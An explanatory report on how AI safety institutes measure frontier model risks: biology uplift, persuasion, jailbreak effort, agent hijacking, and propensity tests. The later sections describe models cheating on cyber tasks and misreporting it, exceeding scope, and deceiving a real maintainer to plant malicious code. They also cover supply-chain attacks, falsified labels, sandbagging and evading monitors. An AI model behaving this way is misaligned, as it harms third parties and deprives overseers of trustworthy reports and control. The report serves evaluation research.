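These studies measure different parts of the same job. An expert writes a test question in the right technical terms and includes the facts needed to answer it, while a novice in the lab has to notice that something is wrong, describe it and recognise a bad answer.

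Language models are especially well suited to writing protocols, because a model can produce almost the whole document and nobody has to carry out the procedure. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) likewise found substantial uplift when novices worked on biology tasks at a computer. Bench work also requires manual skill, good timing and the right materials. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

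A protocol can also pass with a minor error that would ruin an experiment. Models often gave the trial's participants wrong DNA sequences for the cloning task. UK AISI similarly found that models could retrieve sequences from databases but struggled to put them together in the right order.

Another possibility is that participants didn't use the models effectively. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although UK AISI found that models overtook experts in mid-2025 at troubleshooting from images. More practised users might have done better. But the participants who uploaded more images were no more successful at cell culture, so this explanation remains unproven.

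These results are compatible, since AI could greatly improve a novice's plan but only slightly improve their chance of carrying it out. For an attack that depends on laboratory work, the bench trial comes closest to testing the step that matters, although its estimate is the least precise.

### Experiments on persuasion

Persuasion is easier to study than laboratory work because researchers can recruit thousands of people online, and because changing somebody's mind in an experiment is much closer to the feared harm than a laboratory exercise is.

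For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), UK AISI and several universities had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talk to one of 19 language models. The models argued for set positions on 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. On average, a conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points.

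Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, and made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point. Extra training for persuasion made a small open model at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o, so an actor with little computing power could build a persuasive system. In the most persuasive settings, about 30% of the factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

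In June 2026 the institute's researchers published *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compares the persuasiveness of AI and skilled people in four experiments. The 6,923 participants did not know whether a person or an AI was writing to them. The first three experiments measured opinions on British policies.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
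|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later trained for another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, but their improvement was not statistically significant.

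The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Its replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can deliver, and it may not carry over to speech or in-person meetings.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence, compared with a conversation about something else. This suggests that the AI changed behaviour as well as survey answers, but giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller decision than voting.

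### Size, persistence and reach

To estimate the impact of AI persuasion, an assessor needs to know how far a conversation moves opinion, how long the change lasts and how many people have such conversations. The experiments provide good estimates of the immediate change. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. An assessor concerned with an election should therefore use an effect measured about as long after the conversation as the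 vote will be. The researchers did not test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

The weakest part of the estimate is reach, the share of people who would have such a conversation, because the researchers paid people to take part. If 1% of an electorate had a conversation like those in the 2026 experiments, which typically lasted 14 minutes, average opinion across the electorate would move by about 0.13 points at first and 0.02 points some ten months later. If 20% did, it would move by about 2.6 and 0.4 points. This calculation assumes that everyone responds as the participants did and that no rival campaign uses AI to argue the other side.

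UK AISI's survey of nearly 2,500 voters implies that 13% of eligible voters used chatbots to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, which gives some idea of how many people AI could reach. But looking up information is different from talking to a system that somebody has instructed to persuade. In a separate experiment, the institute found that chatbots and internet search improved people's political knowledge about equally.

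### Cost, ethics and participants

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to a post for METR (2026) by one of the trial's senior authors. The cost was about $12,400 per participant and almost a fifth of the American institute's annual budget. Most of the costs are fixed, so testing an additional model in the same trial is fairly cheap. According to the post, the shortage of people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money.

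Trials are also slow. Four new frontier models came out during this one, and companies often release a model only days or a few weeks after finishing it. The METR post proposes large trials about twice a year, with automated tests for models that appear in between. This schedule would work only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it can't do with an open-weight model.

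Safety requirements limit what a biology trial can show. An ethics board and a biosafety committee approved the novice trial, which used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate so that nobody carried out the process from start to finish. These precautions made the trial less like a real attack. In the persuasion experiments, the main danger came from the data. The researchers published only 24 example conversations, partly because the rest often contained personal information and partly because someone could use them to train a more persuasive model.

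The choice of participants also matters. In the laboratory trial, 81% were undergraduates, half came from biological fields, and everyone worked alone. A real group might have more time, stronger motives or an expert among its members. In its post, METR argues that trials with teams of experts are essential but will be harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define. The participants in the persuasion experiments had signed up for paid online studies and were talking to strangers. People who would never start such a conversation may respond differently, and a friend or a doctor may be more persuasive than any of the human experts the AI beat.

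## Tests of safeguards against misuse

The AI group in the novice laboratory trial used models with safety classifiers turned off. A member of the public who asked the same questions would have to get past refusal training, filters that monitor the conversation and staff who ban accounts. A capability therefore becomes a misuse risk only if attackers can defeat these safeguards or find a model without them. For example, if a model would double an attacker's chance of success but its safeguards stop 95 of every 100 attackers, only the other five get that increase.

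Institutes measure how much effort it takes to defeat a system's safeguards. A pass-or-fail test would be little help in estimating how many attackers succeed, because every system would fail it. UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of malicious requests, in every system it has tested.

### Measures of effort

UK AISI's testers pose as attackers, and the institute reports their effort mainly in hours of expert work. Hours are easy to compare between models, but they depend on who does the work. UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its own specialists.

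It also matters whether one method works for many requests, since someone planning an attack may have dozens of questions. If a universal jailbreak takes seven hours to find and the attacker has 50 questions, the search averages about eight minutes per question. If every question needed its own seven-hour search, they would take 350 hours, or about two months of full-time work.

The number of attempts matters most when a company watches for abuse. Suppose a request gets past the safeguards 1% of the time. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, but about a 10% chance if the company closes the account after ten. New accounts, computing time and hired specialists cost money, so an evaluator can also measure the effort in money and compare it with the budget of the attacker in the threat model.

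Finally, testers check how useful a jailbroken model's answers are, because the model may comply but answer poorly. UK AISI counts a universal jailbreak as strong if the answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. It cautions that a high compliance rate may not indicate risk, because the information could be wrong or too hard for a novice to understand.

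### How much the effort varies

UK AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert used a publicly known vulnerability to break the first system in 10 minutes. Breaking the second took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. Several companies had added layers of safeguards, including better safety training and real-time monitoring.

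DSIT presented this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. But UK AISI did not name the systems, so it's unclear whether the same company made both. This matters because some companies' systems are much easier to break than others released at about the same time. The ratio is also imprecise. If each time comes from a single search, and a tester is equally likely to succeed in any given minute, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the average times runs from barely above 1 to more than 1,500. The fact that the second system required a new attack is probably better evidence of progress than the ratio.

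Making safeguards take 40 times as much effort to break also doesn't necessarily cut the risk to one-fortieth. Suppose that, of 100 would-be attackers, 40 would persist for more than 10 minutes and 10 for more than seven hours. If they were as skilled as the testers, the stronger safeguards would cut the number who get through from 40 to 10. That number could rise again if one of the ten published the method.

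Safeguards against biological misuse have improved the most. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a UK AISI researcher, reports that breaking them takes five hours, compared with 10 minutes for safeguards against other harmful content. One reason is that companies build some monitors for a single category of request. Another is that a category with few harmless uses is easier to block without turning away legitimate customers. UK AISI also found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

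Requests with both harmless and harmful uses are harder for safeguards to handle. FedScoop reported that on the DualChem chemistry test, the models' judgements of how dangerous a question was differed significantly from the experts'. Such misjudgements can lead a model to refuse harmless questions or answer dangerous ones.

A model's general ability barely predicts how well its safeguards work. UK AISI compared models' scores on the GPQA science questions with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition. The R² was 0.097, so capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. UK AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money a company puts into them, so an assessor has to test each system and each kind of misuse separately.

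### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure DeepSeek model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

This is a large difference, but the test covered only one well-known technique. A determined expert could do much better against the American models, as UK AISI's record of finding universal jailbreaks suggests. The 8% is also a share of requests, so it doesn't show how often a refused request would succeed on another try.

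CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which malicious instructions divert an agent from its user's task. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents based on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. A company that installs such an agent is the victim of a hijacking, so it has good reason to keep the safeguards and to care how well they work.

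CAISI's next two evaluations reported no jailbreak results. In late 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, for capability and political censorship. CAISI (2026) then examined the capabilities and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

In July 2026, the British and American institutes jointly tested another Moonshot model, Kimi K3. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The institutes had switched off the American closed models' system-level safeguards to measure those models' full ability, so the test doesn't show how well those safeguards would have worked on the same tasks.

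| Chinese model | Results published | Capability compared with American models | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | 94% of malicious requests answered, against 8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | 40% on the Cybench hacking test, against 73.5% for GPT-5 | No result reported |
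| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind | No result reported |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Reached step 17 of 32 on The Last Ones, against 28.5 for the best American models | Did not prevent attempts at offensive cyber work |

CAISI based the eight-month figure on ability scores from a statistical model much like the one NIST tried on 22 frontier models. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 13 times as high. GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

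DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI's tests, some of which used private questions, put it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

### Did the comparisons serve policy?

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and to look for security vulnerabilities and foreign influence. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The term "adversary AI" for Chinese models appeared in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025).

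The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* argues that CAISI probably has its own political agenda. It notes that CAISI's chart for V4 Pro shows a widening gap between American and Chinese models, while an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady one.

CAISI took some precautions against bias in that evaluation. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one test to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, a result that does not support the claim that American AI dominates.

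Politics seems to have had more influence on what CAISI measured. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, but it did not report an equivalent count for American government narratives. The jailbreak and hijacking figures can be accurate even if the choice of tests was political. They support a claim about particular models, but Lutnick's conclusion about foreign AI in general is much broader.

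In November 2026 a joint congressional report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommended building an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models. It warned that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. That claim needs public testing, but CAISSI was still not publishing its assessments, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*.

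### When testers fail to break a safeguard

If testers make 300 independent attempts to break a system's safeguards and all of them fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 1%. At that rate, another 300 attempts would still have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. The limit also applies only to the kinds of attack the testers tried, so other kinds could succeed more often.

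Safeguards also change after a test. Companies fix the weaknesses testers report, but a new version of the model may introduce others. UK AISI sometimes receives a model whose safeguards differ from those of the public version, so even an up-to-date result may not apply to the product people use.

### Open-weight models and the 4 to 7 month gap

People who download an open-weight model can cheaply remove its refusal training, and its developer can't ban them or fix weaknesses in their copies. Davies reports that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights after the joint test. These problems therefore now apply to that model too.

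Developers can try to build a safeguard into the weights by leaving hazardous material out of the training data. In October 2026 AISI found that this was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo it.

For most other capabilities, safeguards on closed models only delay misuse until an open-weight model catches up. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at the time, matched closed models released four months earlier. The 7-month figure comes from simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven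 months earlier.

To see how the gap affects probability, suppose 100 people a month want to use the newest cyber capabilities in an attack, and the safeguards on closed models stop 95 of them. Over a six-month gap, 30 people get help. Once an open-weight model has the same capabilities, nobody needs a jailbreak. If half of the 100 can run the model, 50 people get help every month. If the gap were four months instead of seven, the higher rate would start three months earlier, and 135 more people would get help. These numbers are invented, and getting help doesn't guarantee a successful attack.

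The safeguards' effect on total harm therefore depends partly on what defenders do during the gap, which UK AISI calls an "adaptation buffer". If they fix the weaknesses that attackers could exploit with the new capabilities, fewer attacks will succeed later. If they do nothing, the safeguards will have delayed much of the harm without preventing it.

The estimate of the gap is uncertain. The institute has few simulated networks, so it treats them as weaker evidence than the short tasks. It also did little to optimise the open-weight models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

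Kimi K3 first completed The Last Ones about three months after Claude Mythos Preview did, but it may trail the best closed models by much longer in carrying out reliable and severe attacks. It succeeded in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models had succeeded in six or seven of ten. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32%, up from GLM-5.2's 24%. But it did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models achieved it in 20 on average.

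Open-weight models can also make attempts cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on tasks that both models solved every time. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about 45 times as many attempts at such tasks with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The estimated gap of four to seven months between open-weight and closed models applies only to cyber capabilities, and the institute warns against drawing conclusions about other areas from it. In late 2025 the institute used external data to estimate a general gap of four to eight months, but that data came from tests in areas such as mathematics, reasoning and software. Those tests don't show how soon an open-weight model could give a novice as much help in a biology laboratory as the best closed model.

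## Tests of unintended behaviour

Safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing a model, but a model can also do harm that nobody asked for, such as when it breaks a rule to finish a task. Institutes study this with propensity tests, in which evaluators build a situation where the model could misbehave and count how often it does.

A capability test measures whether an agent can do something, such as break into a server, while a propensity test measures whether it would do so uninvited. In the capability test, the evaluator tells the agent to break in, supplies good tools and allows many attempts, because one success proves the ability. In the propensity test, the evaluator gives the agent some other job and forbids access to the server but leaves it within reach. The evaluator must not encourage a break-in, because an agent that attacks on request is only following instructions. One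 break-in is not enough evidence, since the evaluator wants to know how often it happens. The agent also needs an acceptable way to end the run without breaking in, even if that means reporting that it couldn't do the job.

### Cheating on cyber tasks

Each of UK AISI's capture-the-flag challenges has a set scope and rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (UK AISI, July 2026) defines cheating as leaving that scope or breaking a rule to reach the goal. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the cheating rates across 475 runs per model. The intervals below assume that the runs were independent, and would be wider if the runs repeated a small number of tasks.

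| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 11.0–17.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 9.6–15.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 8.5–14.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 6.5–11.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 5.4–10.2% |

OpenAI's three models together cheated in 12.7% of runs and Anthropic's two in 8.4%, a difference too large to be due to chance if the runs were independent. The differences between models from the same company are small enough that they could be due to chance. UK AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal.

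The institute used a language model as a monitor to read each run's reasoning and actions. It checked the monitor against cases of cheating that people had found by hand, but the monitor may miss some cheating, so the measured rates are lower bounds. For example, if the monitor caught four cheating runs in five, GPT-5.6 Sol's true rate would be nearly 16%.

When asked afterwards, the models didn't consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either, though in some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

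Undetected cheating inflates a capability score. UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to the best of its knowledge, none of those results include a successful cheat. Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly affect METR's evaluation of the model. Cheating can also threaten the evaluator's security. When UK AISI accidentally set one model an impossible task, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt failed, but the institute said it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

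### The incident of July 2026

On 28 July, a week after the study appeared, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Agents in a cyber evaluation had been acting against real people and organisations since 25 July. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had run seven models on two cyber ranges, 122 times in all, with internet access. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

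In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. A human maintainer refused. UK AISI had not seen a model try to deceive real people in this way before. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but in several cases only somebody's vigilance had prevented harm.

Models misbehaved in 10 of 122 runs (8%), but the rate varied widely between models. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44. The runs also weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

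The design of the test contributed to the agents' behaviour. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the classifiers that block cyberattacks, and it hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led agents to believe that they couldn't solve the task within its intended scope. But some agents acted the same way when they had all the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain what happened. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) held the institute responsible, writing that it had "accidentally attacked other companies while running an evaluation".

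UK AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It also stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to the most capable models. It then promised finer controls on network traffic, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. Staff would have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, warned that detection after the fact would not be enough.

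On 1 October the AI Security Institute published an update on the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained. Three weeks later it followed with an inquiry into why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. Anthropic had said it would examine the transcripts too. Cyber range testing had resumed by the time of the Zero Energy results in December, and Mathur quotes the institute as saying that all of those runs took place without internet access.

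### The simulated supply-chain attacks

A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they already trust, as the attempt on the open-source project would have done. UK AISI built a propensity test from such cases and ran it on GPT-6 Astra before the model's release. The model faced a difficult cyber challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, in an environment where internet access seemed to be on by accident. It could not reach any real system, because other language models simulated the responses to all its actions.

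According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra carried such an attack through to the end in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. Skill may account for part of the increase, since a weaker model might try an attack and fail to complete it. Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

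OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published 25 days before the institute's own account, gives a lower rate, with attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%). It isn't clear why the two figures differ. The instructions in the 499 runs didn't mention whether the internet was in scope. When UK AISI ruled it out more explicitly, attacks fell to 2 in 500 runs (0.4%, with a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 1.4%), about one-thirtieth of the earlier rate.

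### From a test rate to ordinary use

A rate like 29.2% is only one of three numbers an assessor needs to estimate the probability of a successful attack in ordinary use. The test does not measure the other two, which are how often agents meet such a situation and how often safeguards stop an attack. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 jobs resembles the simulation and that safeguards stop nine attacks in ten. Of a million jobs, 100 would resemble the simulation, about 29 would lead to an attack and about 3 attacks would get through. If 1 job in 100 resembled it, about 290 attacks would get through.

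Even the ranking of two models can depend on which situation the evaluator builds. OpenAI's system card includes several tests of the same models by OpenAI and Apollo Research:

| Behaviour counted | Tester | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a supply-chain attack in a simulation | UK AISI | 29.2% | 6.3% |
| Attacking an off-limits system during very hard hacking tasks | OpenAI | 0% | 55.4% |
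| Working around a warning or barrier in professional tasks | OpenAI | 19% | 64% |
| Falsifying data labels in a research task | Apollo Research | 0.17% | 36% |
| Serious misbehaviour in replayed coding tasks from OpenAI staff | OpenAI | 0.063% | 0.135% |

Astra did worse than its predecessor in UK AISI's simulation and better in the other four tests. The first two rows alone could be used to argue that either model is safer. The last row comes closest to ordinary work, because OpenAI took 54,218 real tasks and had each model redo the final turn with simulated tools. That row also has by far the lowest rates for GPT-5.6 Sol. But these were coding tasks inside one company, and OpenAI doesn't treat the rates as a direct measure of safety among its customers.

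Instructions also affect how models behave in office work. In OpenAI's workplace tests, which it designed to provoke mistakes, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38% of runs. When the instructions included a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, the rate was 7.4%. Customers get that policy by default, so a test without it overstates how often they would face unauthorised transactions.

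### What a clean record can show

Suppose a model misbehaves in none of n test runs. If its true chance of misbehaving in each run is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n, this is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 2.996/n. Statisticians round the bound to 3/n and call this the rule of three.

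A hundred runs without an event can therefore exclude a rate above 3%, but excluding a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such runs. Even then, the true rate could be just below 1 in 10,000, in which case a million similar jobs would produce almost 100 events. Running long tests this many times is expensive. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, so 30,000 runs at that price would cost about $5 million, or half the American institute's annual budget.

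Apollo's data-labelling test shows that good evidence about a model's behaviour under one prompt can be misleading about its behaviour under another. In 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate labels would cause, Astra falsified no labels, so the upper bound on the rate is 0.015%. Without the explanation, it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, more than eleven times that bound.

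The rule also assumes that runs are independent and that every event is detected. If a monitor catches only 80% of events, the bound becomes 3/(0.8n), and ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 37,500 runs. Repeating scenarios can also make the bound look tighter than it is. Suppose an evaluator runs 300 scenarios 100 times each, and the model's behaviour depends entirely on the scenario. The 30,000 clean runs then contain only 300 independent observations, so the bound is 1% rather than 0.01%.

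UK AISI also looked for sabotage by Astra while it helped with AI safety research in a simulated company, and found none. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of runs, so readers can't use this result to work out an upper bound on the rate of sabotage.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises a test and may behave differently because of it. The model might behave well because it predicts that it will be graded, or misbehave because it treats the situation as unreal.

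Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs that it takes to be real and in 2% of runs that it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of the tests, the evaluator will measure 6%, which is too low. If recognition raises the rate to 20% instead, the evaluator will measure 15%, which is too high. The evaluator can't correct either figure without knowing how often the model recognised the test and how that changed its behaviour.

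Models now often mention in their reasoning that they may be being tested. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning expressed awareness of an evaluation in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Because of this high awareness, and because it had only three days for its tests, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

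The rates were lower in OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, at 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but still well above the 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI then removed the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test. Astra still drew about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 53% fewer on the full set. Stated awareness of being tested therefore doesn't explain the difference between the models, though this check can't detect awareness that a model never writes down.

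UK AISI's supply-chain simulation has the same weakness. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies. If it attacked only when it had good reason to think that nobody could get hurt, the 29.2% is much weaker evidence about real networks. But a model can also be wrong about this, as in earlier incidents where models from other companies stated that parts of a real environment were simulated and then acted outside their scope. After reviewing the transcripts, the institute thought Astra might attempt such attacks outside a simulation, and it began follow-up experiments on how awareness of being in a simulation affects the model's actions.

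Evaluators find it difficult to make test environments realistic and remove clues that the model is being tested. In April 2026 UK AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox (a closed computing environment) on its own research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. OpenAI measures realism by asking another model to pick the real run from a pair in which the other is simulated. For Astra, the judge model chose the simulated run 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart.

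### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If it can solve 60% of a set of dangerous tasks but deliberately fails half of the ones it can solve, it scores 30%, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that it needs fewer safeguards. Sandbagging mostly makes low scores less reliable, since a high score is still good evidence of ability unless the model cheated.

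The available evidence mainly shows that models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when told to. On OpenAI's instructions, Astra underperformed strategically and evaded monitors built to catch sandbagging. In another test, Astra sometimes wrote much less when told that a monitor was reading its reasoning, which occasionally let it escape detection. OpenAI notes that its findings on evasion come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade. They therefore don't show how often Astra would underperform without being told to.

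The capability matters because evaluators rely heavily on written reasoning. Without it, they may be unable to tell a deliberate failure from an honest one. Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than that of earlier models, and the model can also do more without writing any reasoning. UK AISI's tests suggest that such a model may be able to complete tasks about ten times as long as before without written reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning in unrelated text, so evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

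Institutes have started to test detection methods as well as models. In December 2025, UK AISI published an auditing game that compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging. In an auditing game, one team prepares models that may be hiding an ability, and another team tries to identify which ones are. Because the first team knows the right answer, the institute can count how often each method is wrong, which it can't do in ordinary testing. A method that catches models trained to underperform could still miss one that underperforms in a way nobody planned.

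### Do contrived scenarios exaggerate the danger?

Sceptics have good reasons to discount these rates. Evaluators choose unusually hard or impossible tasks, leave a forbidden route open and switch off protections that customers would have. OpenAI says it repeatedly revised one of its tests to elicit the behaviour it was looking for. A high rate under such conditions partly reflects the evaluator's skill at eliciting misbehaviour, and would usually overestimate how often agents misbehave in everyday use.

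The July incident is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, not trying to provoke misbehaviour, and the agents tried to deceive real people. The conditions were still unusual, with a hacking task and no cyber classifiers, so the incident can't be used to estimate how often agents would do this in ordinary use. But it shows that an agent can take such actions outside a simulation without being asked. Ordinary users also give agents internet access, vague instructions and tasks that turn out to be impossible.

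Contrived tests are most useful to a risk assessor for finding out what makes misbehaviour more or less likely. When UK AISI clarified the scope, attacks fell from 60 to 2, a result that is useful to anyone who writes instructions for an agent, whatever the rate of attacks in ordinary use. Past incidents help evaluators decide which test situations to build, and UK AISI thinks it can scale this method up substantially. But tests modelled on past incidents may miss kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown. UK AISI calls finding these failures an "urgent and open technical question".

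## Evidence from systems already in use

Evaluators can model a test on a past incident only if someone noticed and recorded it. Records of real use also cover steps in a threat model that laboratories can't reproduce. Surveys can show how many people use a chatbot in a risky way, and an attempted break-in shows whether a real organisation's defences stopped an agent and, if they failed, how much harm resulted. But nobody controls the conditions, so it is hard to tell what caused an outcome or how often it would happen again.

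### What the institutes collect

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a survey of 2,028 people in Britain. A third had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the previous year, 8% did so every week and 4% every day. The daily figure, which has a margin of error of less than one percentage point, corresponds to about two million adults. Laboratory tests could not have produced this estimate, but it measures only exposure, and an assessor would also need to know what share of these people come to harm.

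The institute looked for signs of harm in an online forum for users of AI companions. When the service went down, some users described withdrawal-like symptoms, such as anxiety and poor sleep. This shows that some people depend on the service. But the people who post during an outage are probably the most attached, so the posts can't show how common dependence is.

UK AISI has also tracked public software interfaces that connect agents to financial services, and sorted them by how much they let an agent do. By the summer of 2025, developers were publishing many more interfaces that let an agent carry out transactions instead of only reading data. These counts are a useful early sign of growing autonomy, although they don't show how much each interface is used.

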